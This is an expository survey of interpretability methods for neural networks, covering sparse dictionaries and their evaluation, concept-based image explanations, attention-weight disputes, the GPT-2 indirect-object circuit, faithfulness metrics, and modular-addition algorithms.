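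Related models change what the dictionary reconstructs. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, so its units describe what the block does as well as what it produces. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared code. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how one unit affects another. They take a lot of compute to train because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. According to Barez and colleagues, training a full set for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours on high-end processors.

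### Finding concepts in images

Researchers had applied the same idea to image classifiers before SAEs became popular. Wang and colleagues clustered activation vectors and interpreted each cluster by looking at the image patches that produced its vectors. ACE improved on this by using image segments at several scales, so it could find both a small texture and a whole wheel. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) replaced the clustering with NMF, so it could represent one patch as a mix of several concepts in different amounts.

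CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) also uses NMF. It collects the activations of *n* images or patches as the rows of a matrix *A*, and looks for a code matrix *Z* and a dictionary *D* that minimise

‖*A* − *ZD*ᵀ‖, with no negative entries in *Z* or *D*

It then applies NMF again within the network to divide a concept into sub-concepts. It estimates a concept's importance by measuring how sensitive the output is to that concept. The user sees a short list of concepts for a class, each with example patches and an importance score.

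### Decomposing weights

Sharkey and colleagues object that sparse dictionaries decompose activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, while the weights implement the mechanisms. Even with good atoms, researchers must still work out how the network computes one atom from another, and the field has paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure that dictionaries find.

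Decomposing the weights means writing them as a sum of simpler parts, each ideally performing one recognisable step. The small network's first layer has a stripes part, which adds *s* to both neurons, and a grass part, which adds *g* to neuron *a* and −*g* to neuron *b*. The stripes part contributes 2*s* to the zebra score and the grass part contributes *g* − *g* = 0, so deleting the grass part doesn't change any score. This account is faithful to the mechanism however often stripes and grass occur together.

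Finding that division without knowing it in advance is harder. Singular value decomposition, a counterpart of PCA for matrices, doesn't identify it, because both of the weight matrix's singular values are √2 and every pair of perpendicular input directions works equally well. Requiring each picture to use as few parts as possible brings back the merging problem. The weights can also be split into a part that adds *s* − *g* to both neurons and a part that adds 2*g* to neuron *a*, and a picture with both stripes and grass needs only the second part. In the collection where stripes and grass usually occur together, this division uses 0.7 parts per picture on average, compared with 1.0 for the stripes and grass parts. Working with weights brings the explanation closer to the mechanism, but it still requires a good constraint.

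### Rebuilding the activations

Three claims about a dictionary need separate evidence: that it rebuilds the activations, that its units look meaningful, and that the network uses them.

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than the average activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report 0.85 for a JumpReLU SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The unexplained 15 per cent of the variance can still matter a great deal to the network. Researchers can test this by replacing the real activations with the reconstructions and letting the model continue. Sharkey and colleagues cite such a test on GPT-4, using a dictionary with 16 million units, in which the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained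 with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2 small, such a replacement lowered performance by 10 per cent when the SAE had been trained on data for the specific task, and by 40 per cent when it had been trained on general text.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear model could predict much of the SAEs' error from the original activations, which suggests that SAEs consistently miss some kinds of structure. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but a dictionary large enough to have one unit for every data point would explain nothing.

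A good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and combined an average of about 20 to make each activation vector. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of units and level of sparsity. When every feature was equally common, three of the four reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all of them.

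When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to discover a rare but dangerous behaviour. However, the artificial features occurred independently, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

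### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

SAE units often look meaningful to people who inspect them, but they are an unreliable list of a network's concepts. Some units never activate, and others duplicate each other. Barez and colleagues report that units that never activate can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a poorly tuned dictionary.

Feature splitting occurs when one unit in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A unit for the word "bank" might split into units for investment banks and river banks, which would be an improvement, or into several that merely detect the word in different contexts. Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault. Because of splitting, the number of concepts a network appears to have depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

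Feature absorption is more clearly a fault. A general unit fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a unit for words starting with "s" stays off for "short" because a separate unit for "short" is active. Anyone using the general unit as a detector would miss such cases without warning. The small network's "stripes" unit fails similarly when it stays off for a zebra on grass. A supervised probe trained on words that start with "s" will still detect "short", which helps show what the general unit misses.

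The training data also affect which units appear. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs trained on conversations that had good units for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on general text had none. This dependence is awkward for a method originally meant to find the network's basic units.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. For an SAE with 131,000 units trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several kinds of SAE. SAEs with the ordinary ReLU and penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. But TopK was the best at recovering features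 from the artificial data, so neither kind is clearly better overall. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that this instability is less serious than one would expect from the 30 per cent figure. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare details of wording.

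Their experiments on artificial data suggest an explanation. Some concepts occupy a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction, and different runs find the same space but divide it differently. The small network has the same ambiguity when stripes and grass are uncorrelated and equally variable, because every pair of perpendicular directions is then an equally good PCA solution. A researcher could therefore trust the space more than any single unit within it.

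### Interpretable units from random networks

Reading through 131,000 units by hand is impractical, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each unit from examples that activate it. They then test whether the description predicts when the unit is active in new text. A high score on this test shows that a short description fits the unit's activity.

The score doesn't show that the unit reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and found that the usual scores did not distinguish them from trained ones. One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even random weights turn the same word into similar vectors, so an SAE can find a unit for that word, and a language model can describe it accurately.

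Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the atoms stayed at random directions. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so each unit responded to a random pattern. In a third, the soft-frozen baseline, each atom could move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher.

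With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 for interpretability and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Even with a random encoder, about 30 per cent of units scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Random atoms did as well as trained ones, at 0.70, in a test of how well the single best unit could identify a concept such as a text's sentiment or language. With more than 70,000 units to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

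These results are strong evidence against using such scores alone, but the soft-frozen baseline is not fully random, because its atoms can still learn a good deal. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets an atom turn about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The baselines with completely fixed parts reconstructed activations much less well, explaining about 60% of the variance compared with 85% for the trained JumpReLU SAE.

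### How coherent people find the units

People can also judge the units directly. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with units found by CRAFT in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Of the 481 people recruited for three online experiments, 392 completed them successfully.

In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine for contrast, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time, and the choice should be easy if the unit responds to a clear visual pattern. In the first experiment, if all the strongly activating images showed fish and the contrasting ones showed dogs, participants could pick the fish without noticing what the unit responded to. The other two experiments therefore tried to take the contrasting images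 from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons, % correct | CRAFT units, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: original task | ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| II: similar categories | ResNet50 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| III: similar categories | VGG16 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

CRAFT units were easier to recognise than neurons in every experiment, and their advantage tended to grow in deeper layers. ResNet50 and VGG16 seemed about equally interpretable when people looked at neurons, but ResNet50 was more interpretable when they looked at CRAFT units. ResNet50's CRAFT units were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which fits the idea that superposition hides some of the network's structure.

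The difference is real but modest, since people recognised the pattern in more than three-quarters of the neuron trials. The selection of units may also have helped CRAFT. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues collected the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten units from that layer's activations on those images, and tested the unit that was most often the strongest. The result may not hold for a typical unit from a dictionary fitted to the whole layer. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that their control for image categories worked only partly.

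More importantly, the experiments measure plausibility, not whether the network uses the pattern people see. Colin and colleagues separately used gradients to check the units' influence and found that the CRAFT units influenced the output at least as much as the neurons did. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the pattern people noticed caused the influence.

### Whether the network uses the units

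*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tested whether the concepts and importance scores that users see could account for an image classifier's outputs. Earlier studies had mostly deleted concepts and checked whether the output changed. For example, ACE's evaluation painted the relevant pixels grey, and CRAFT's evaluation set a concept's coefficient to zero. Both methods can produce inputs or activations unlike any the network normally encounters.

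Their alternative, called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results:

predicted score for class *i* = Σ (importance of concept *k* for class *i*) × (amount of concept *k*)

It then compares these predictions with the network's real scores for every class. In the small network, a picture with stripes has 1.41 of the stripes atom, so an importance of 1.41 for stripes and 0 for grass predicts every zebra score correctly. Giving grass an importance of 1.41 as well would predict a score of 2 for bare grass, but the true score is 0.

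An earlier measure, used to evaluate ICE, would miss that mistake because it rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's own final layer without using the importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja confirmed the problem by testing deliberately spoiled explanations. The ICE measure gave a perfect result even with random importance scores. Another measure, from a method called ConceptSHAP, fits a small neural network to the concepts. That network matched the classifier's top answer for 9 per cent of images when the explanation was perfect and 97.6 per cent when it was completely random. Only SURF ranked the explanations correctly.

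They then compared seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs into the categories of a standard dataset, allowing each method five concepts per category. The error below is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong categories.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error | Same top answer as the network, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Sparse dictionary | 0.195 | 99.2 |
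| HU-MCD | Multidimensional concepts, with image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | Multidimensional concepts | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | NMF | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | Repeated NMF | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | Concepts chosen to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2 |

CRAFT's units did well in the experiments with people, but here its explanations had an error close to the 0.883 measured for random explanations in the earlier check. ICE nearly always picks the right category but misplaces more than half of the probability, so agreement on the top answer is not enough. The SAE came closest to the network, but on another task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the SAE's explanations were still wrong by an average of 3.67 years. Allowing more concepts helped some methods, but CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or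 got worse on at least one measure.

SURF is a demanding standard for methods such as CRAFT and ICE, which learn a category's concepts only from images of that category, because it also judges how well those concepts predict the category's score on every other image. An explanation might describe zebra photographs correctly and still fail this test. But a user who wants to know why the network did not answer "zebra" needs an explanation that works on other images too. SURF applies only to the final layer, where the scores are weighted sums, so it cannot evaluate explanations of the middle layers that most SAE research examines.

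Researchers can also test units in those layers by intervening on them. One benchmark tries to change a single fact about a city by swapping SAE units between two inputs. Putting units from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues found that a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this benchmark with more active units. Random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen version reached 0.78. Training the dictionary therefore improved on random atoms, but a successful edit doesn't show that the network itself uses those units. The procedure also learns which units to swap, so it can find a useful combination among thousands of poor ones.

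### Replies from defenders

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They propose their baselines as a minimum test, since a new design that clearly beat these baselines would provide better evidence of real features. This position is reasonable, and the gap between trained dictionaries and fully fixed ones shows that SAEs learn something from the activations.

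Some newer designs address the failures. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains the dictionary to preserve the network's output, so training rewards it less for keeping information that the network ignores. In the small network, such a dictionary could drop grass. The paper also reports that its training runs were robust across two random seeds, but two is a small sample, and runs can score equally well with different dictionaries.

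Another approach changes the network. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and keeps the atoms close to perpendicular, so that each activation vector has only one possible code. This makes the features easier to recover, but they belong to the altered model, and the original may have worked differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a text classifier that computes its answer only from concepts it has discovered, in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. A language model judges whether the concepts are understandable, and training uses its judgement to improve them. The explanation of the last step is faithful by design, but an ordinary neural network still computes how much of each concept a text contains.

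Barez and colleagues note that when a new design improves reconstruction and sparsity scores, it does not reliably give better results on practical tasks. They recommend testing each important unit for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. These are the criteria in their framework for evaluating explanations, except that here a unit counts as sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. A single unit can pass these tests even if most of the dictionary is unreliable, so they are the best support for claims about particular features.

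The tests still need well-chosen comparisons. In the three-unit SAE for the small network, the merged unit is active only when a picture has both stripes and grass. Removing it lowers the zebra score from 2 to 0, and activating it alone raises the score from 0 to 2. The unit therefore appears both necessary and sufficient, even though the grass makes no difference to the score. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that the network detects stripes on grass. Replacing the merged unit with the stripes unit, at its usual strength of 1.41, shows that the grass is irrelevant, because it gives the activations (1, 1) and leaves the score at 2.

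## Manual inspection of neurons, attention and circuits

Replacing the merged unit with the stripes unit was a good test only because someone already suspected that the grass made no difference. In manual inspection, such hypotheses come from a person. A researcher studies a component's activations on many inputs, or the weights around it, and guesses what it does. The researcher then intervenes to test the guess and revises it if the test fails. Plots, statistics and fitted curves often help.

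Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, compare manual inspection to the life sciences, where researchers look for patterns in an organism, divide it into functional parts, locate each function and manipulate the parts experimentally. They argue that sufficiently complex AI systems need to be studied the same way, although this takes more time and labour than running a ready-made method.

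### Neurons that track quotations and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code. The networks process text one character at a time. The paper focuses on the LSTM, a type of recurrent network with memory cells. Each cell holds a number that the network can keep, change or reset at every step.

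"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" coloured each character of a text by the value of one LSTM cell and looked for patterns. One cell's value started high on each line and fell steadily until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotations or code comments, and the value of another rose with the depth of indentation. A probe could have found the quotation cell, but few people would have thought to label text for distance from the start of a line.

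The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, even though training carried error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

The colours show what the cell's value correlates with, but not whether the network uses the cell to decide when to close a quotation. The network's behaviour is some indirect evidence that it does. The network predicted text better than a model that saw only the previous 20 characters, and it had an advantage on special characters that depend on distant text, so it must carry long-range information somewhere. But only an ablation could show that it relies on this cell. A few clear examples are also weak evidence of how the typical cell behaves.

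### Reading the weights of the small network

Weights can show how a neuron affects the output if the researcher reads enough of them. In the small network, grass raises neuron *a*, and *a* feeds into the zebra score with a weight of 1. Someone who stops there will wrongly conclude that grass raises the score. Ablating *a* seems to confirm this, because on a picture of bare grass, the input (0, 1), setting *a* to zero lowers the score from 0 to −1.

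Reading all the weights shows that *b* cancels this contribution, so the total effect of grass is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Ablating *b* on bare grass confirms this by raising the score from 0 to 1, which is the contribution from *a* alone.

The first conclusion correctly described one path but not the whole effect. A large network has too many paths for anyone to inspect them all, so there may always be another neuron like *b* that nobody has looked at.

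### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Cammarata and colleagues (2021) traced such paths through several layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, and its activation falls as the curve rotates away from that orientation. The weights show how the network builds these neurons from simpler detectors for lines and curves in earlier layers. A curve neuron has positive weights from earlier detectors whose orientation matches the curve's at that point in the image, and negative weights from detectors with conflicting orientations. Curve neurons for different orientations have roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

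The researchers then wrote weights by hand according to this rule, and the resulting artificial network also detected curves. This is a demanding test because a vague description of a neuron cannot be turned into working weights. It shows that the rule is enough to detect curves, though other rules might be too. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this rule is that its learned weights match it. Curves are also a favourable case for manual inspection, since these neurons are fairly specific and their weights form visible spatial patterns.

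### The dispute over attention weights

Transformers, and some recurrent networks, have another quantity that looks easy to read. At each position, an attention head computes

output = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*ᵢ is a vector computed from token *i*, and the attention weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. A large αᵢ means that the head takes a large share of its output from token *i*. Many researchers therefore displayed these weights as explanations, and Barez and colleagues describe the debate that followed over whether attention was enough to explain a model.

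Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights do not faithfully explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying text and answering questions. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For many inputs, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Suppose three words have values of 2, 2 and 0. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A reader who sees only one of these sets will credit the output to one word, even though giving the other word the most weight produces the same output.

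Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each input without changing the rest of the network. A real network learns its attention layer together with its other layers and has to produce weights for every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which proved harder. They also found that learned attention weights were useful to a simpler model trained on the same task, so the weights captured something about which words mattered. But on some datasets, a network with equal attention to every word did about as well as the original, so the weights could explain little there. They added that a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false.

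The reply answers the argument from alternative weights fairly well, but it doesn't make a large attention weight a measure of importance. A word's contribution also depends on its value vector, so a word whose value vector is zero contributes nothing, however much attention it receives. In the ERASER benchmark, attention weights were also worse than gradients or LIME at finding the words whose removal changed the output. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can mislead and note that heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. An attention pattern is best treated as a hypothesis about where a head gets its information. Researchers then have to find out what the head passes on and whether later computation depends on it.

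### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for the task that Mahale later reanalysed. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". They measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher score in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

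They worked backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces a head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, such as the direct path from the head to the output. Other heads don't receive the changed activation, so the test separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

Patching showed that three heads in the late layers raised the score of the correct name most. These heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on that name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, Wang and colleagues computed from the model's weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They called the three heads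 name movers.

The researchers then used path patching to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They found four earlier heads that attend to the second "John". When they patched these heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John", so the four heads normally reduce that attention. These heads depend on others that detect the repetition. The circuit thus finds the names, excludes the repeated one and copies the name that remains.

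Some of the heads that detect repetition are induction heads, which researchers already knew from other work. When a sequence such as A B appears and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and helps predict it. These heads show the same attention pattern here, but the circuit uses their output mainly to signal the position of the first "John". Changing that position reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the four later heads did, while changing the repeated name and keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of that patching. Someone who identified the heads from their attention alone would have misjudged their role in this task.

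To check for missing parts, the researchers ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads, which brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven groups. The circuit also includes heads that lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

### Testing the circuit

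Wang and colleagues tested the result against three criteria. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit *C* is fixed at its average activation over the sentences with three unrelated names. *M* is the full model, *K* is a set of heads removed from both *C* and *M*, and *v* is a single head.

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | The gap is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference |
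| **Completeness** | *F*(*C* without *K*) stays close to *F*(*M* without *K*) for every *K* | The gaps are small for random sets and whole groups of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a search |
| **Minimality** | For every *v* there is some *K* such that removing *v* as well changes the circuit's performance | Every head changes it by at least 1% of the original logit difference |

In the earlier example of two neurons that each detect stripes, a circuit that contains only one of them passes the faithfulness test but fails the completeness test. When that neuron is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit can no longer detect stripes, but the network still can, using the other neuron.

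The GPT-2 circuit fails this test in the worst cases, with a gap of 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Nobody could explain the sets of heads that caused these failures, because they mixed several groups. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Tests with random sets and whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but under the search it did about as badly as the full circuit. Minimality is a weak requirement here, because a contribution of 1 per cent is enough to pass.

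The circuit also led to a useful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Their account also leaves out the MLP blocks, although GPT-2 cannot do the task when every block except the first is ablated.

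### What the 87 per cent measures

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They identified six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Seven published studies had each used a different combination.

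On the indirect-object circuit, ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. Some combinations of these choices put the score above 100 per cent or below zero. The combination closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

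The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the circuit is compared with the model. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100 per cent, but scoring each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 200)/2, or 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that scoring each prompt first also raised the real circuit's score, and that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

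These results show that "87 per cent faithful" means little without the procedure used to measure it. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must supply that information itself. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The name movers and the other groups may still have the roles attributed to them, since the evidence for those roles came from separate experiments.

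The small network shows the same dependence. Setting neuron *b* to zero on bare grass changes the score, so *b* seems necessary. If the researcher instead sets *b* to its average over pictures of bare grass, it stays at −1 and the score doesn't change. Whether *b* belongs in the circuit depends on whether cancelling the effect of grass counts as part of the task.

### A complete algorithm for modular addition

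In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came closer to a full mechanism by studying a much smaller target, a one-layer transformer they trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Clock arithmetic does the same with 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network was trained on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. It memorised these quickly but answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

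To find out what it had learned, the researchers looked at how the network's weights and activations varied with the input numbers, and saw waves. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had any real strength in the vectors for the input numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The researchers concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles:

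1. It represents the numbers *m* and *n* by the sines and cosines of *wm* and *wn*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. Its attention heads and MLP block combine these to get the sine and cosine of *w*(*m* + *n*), using identities such as cos *w*(*m* + *n*) = cos *wm* cos *wn* − sin *wm* sin *wn*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms cos *w*(*m* + *n* − *c*), one for each frequency.

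Each cosine is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. For other answers the five waves tend to cancel, so the correct answer wins.

Several tests supported this account. Cosines of the predicted form explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation, and replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas increased the network's loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. If the network had also relied on some other mechanism, removing everything else should have increased the loss.

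This is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score for a set of heads, because the explanation specifies what the components compute and can replace them. But the task has only 12,769 possible inputs and an exact mathematical answer, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even this analysis took a lot of manual effort.

### Similar networks with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change to a network's attention can change the algorithm it learns. They trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which weighted both numbers equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and gave correct answers, but only the one with ordinary attention behaved as expected from the Clock, their name for the angle-adding algorithm.

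The network with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on or near one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The Pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, while the Clock algorithm needs to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do.

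The two algorithms give different scores to each possible answer *c*:

Clock: cos *w*(*m* + *n* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*m* − *n*)/2)| × cos *w*(*m* + *n* − *c*)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the slice is hard to identify. The constant-attention network had this weakness. With only one circle left in its input vectors, it was right 32.8 per cent of the time and failed for particular differences between the numbers. With three circles it was right 91.4 per cent of the time, because the network could use one circle where another failed.

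For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, even though it described the wrong algorithm. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have taken that as partial confirmation and attributed the rest to noise.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clearly circular input vectors, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left their algorithms for later work. These shares may not apply to ordinary training, because the standard for a circle was strict and the experiments deliberately varied the strength of attention. They still show that an explanation of one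 network, however well tested, may not hold for another.

Later work suggests that the variety may be partly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind the different solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports waves and trigonometric identities in a very different kind of model, which does the sums with images of numbers. Both results fit the idea that networks often learn related solutions. However, researchers who study modular addition now know to look for waves, which may influence what they find.

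### What researchers notice and what they overlook

The main advantage of manual inspection is that people can notice things they were not looking for, such as the backup heads in GPT-2. Kästner and Crook give an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why CLIP treats the written word like the object it names. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and helps predict others like it.

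The same reliance on people means that even a careful researcher can miss a simple mechanism by choosing the wrong tool. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication used the Fourier transform that had worked for addition and found that the network used every frequency, so its algorithm seemed hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the complexity came from the transform. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. For example, if numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by 7 and the base is 3, then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to these powers, the same network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups.

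The published record overstates how well manual inspection works because of how tasks and results are selected. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm could solve it, and modular addition has an exact solution. These were sensible places to start, but we can't infer from these successes how many of a model's behaviours could be explained the same way. Researchers are also less likely to write up studies that find no clear mechanism. To estimate the success rate fairly, they would have to choose behaviours before looking inside the model and report every attempt.

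The most obvious limit of manual inspection is scale. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and was already far smaller than the leading models when Wang and colleagues studied it. They also took a preliminary look at the next larger version, GPT-2 medium, and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer. Some of these heads attended to neither name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

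### What automated circuit discovery takes over

Automated circuit discovery replaces the manual search for components that matter, which is the slowest part of this work. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) works backwards from the output, ablating each connection in turn and keeping those whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen threshold. Subnetwork probing instead learns which components to switch off, with the aim of removing as many as possible while preserving the output. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation, which is faster but less exact.

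Miller and colleagues tested all three algorithms on tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits were known. In earlier tests, the algorithms had seemed to make mistakes. In one network, the reference circuit included a connection that carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but replacing its activation with one from another input does not, and the algorithms used replacement. When the reference circuit was also defined by replacement, all three algorithms found it perfectly. This is encouraging evidence that the search works, though only for very small networks with clean mechanisms.

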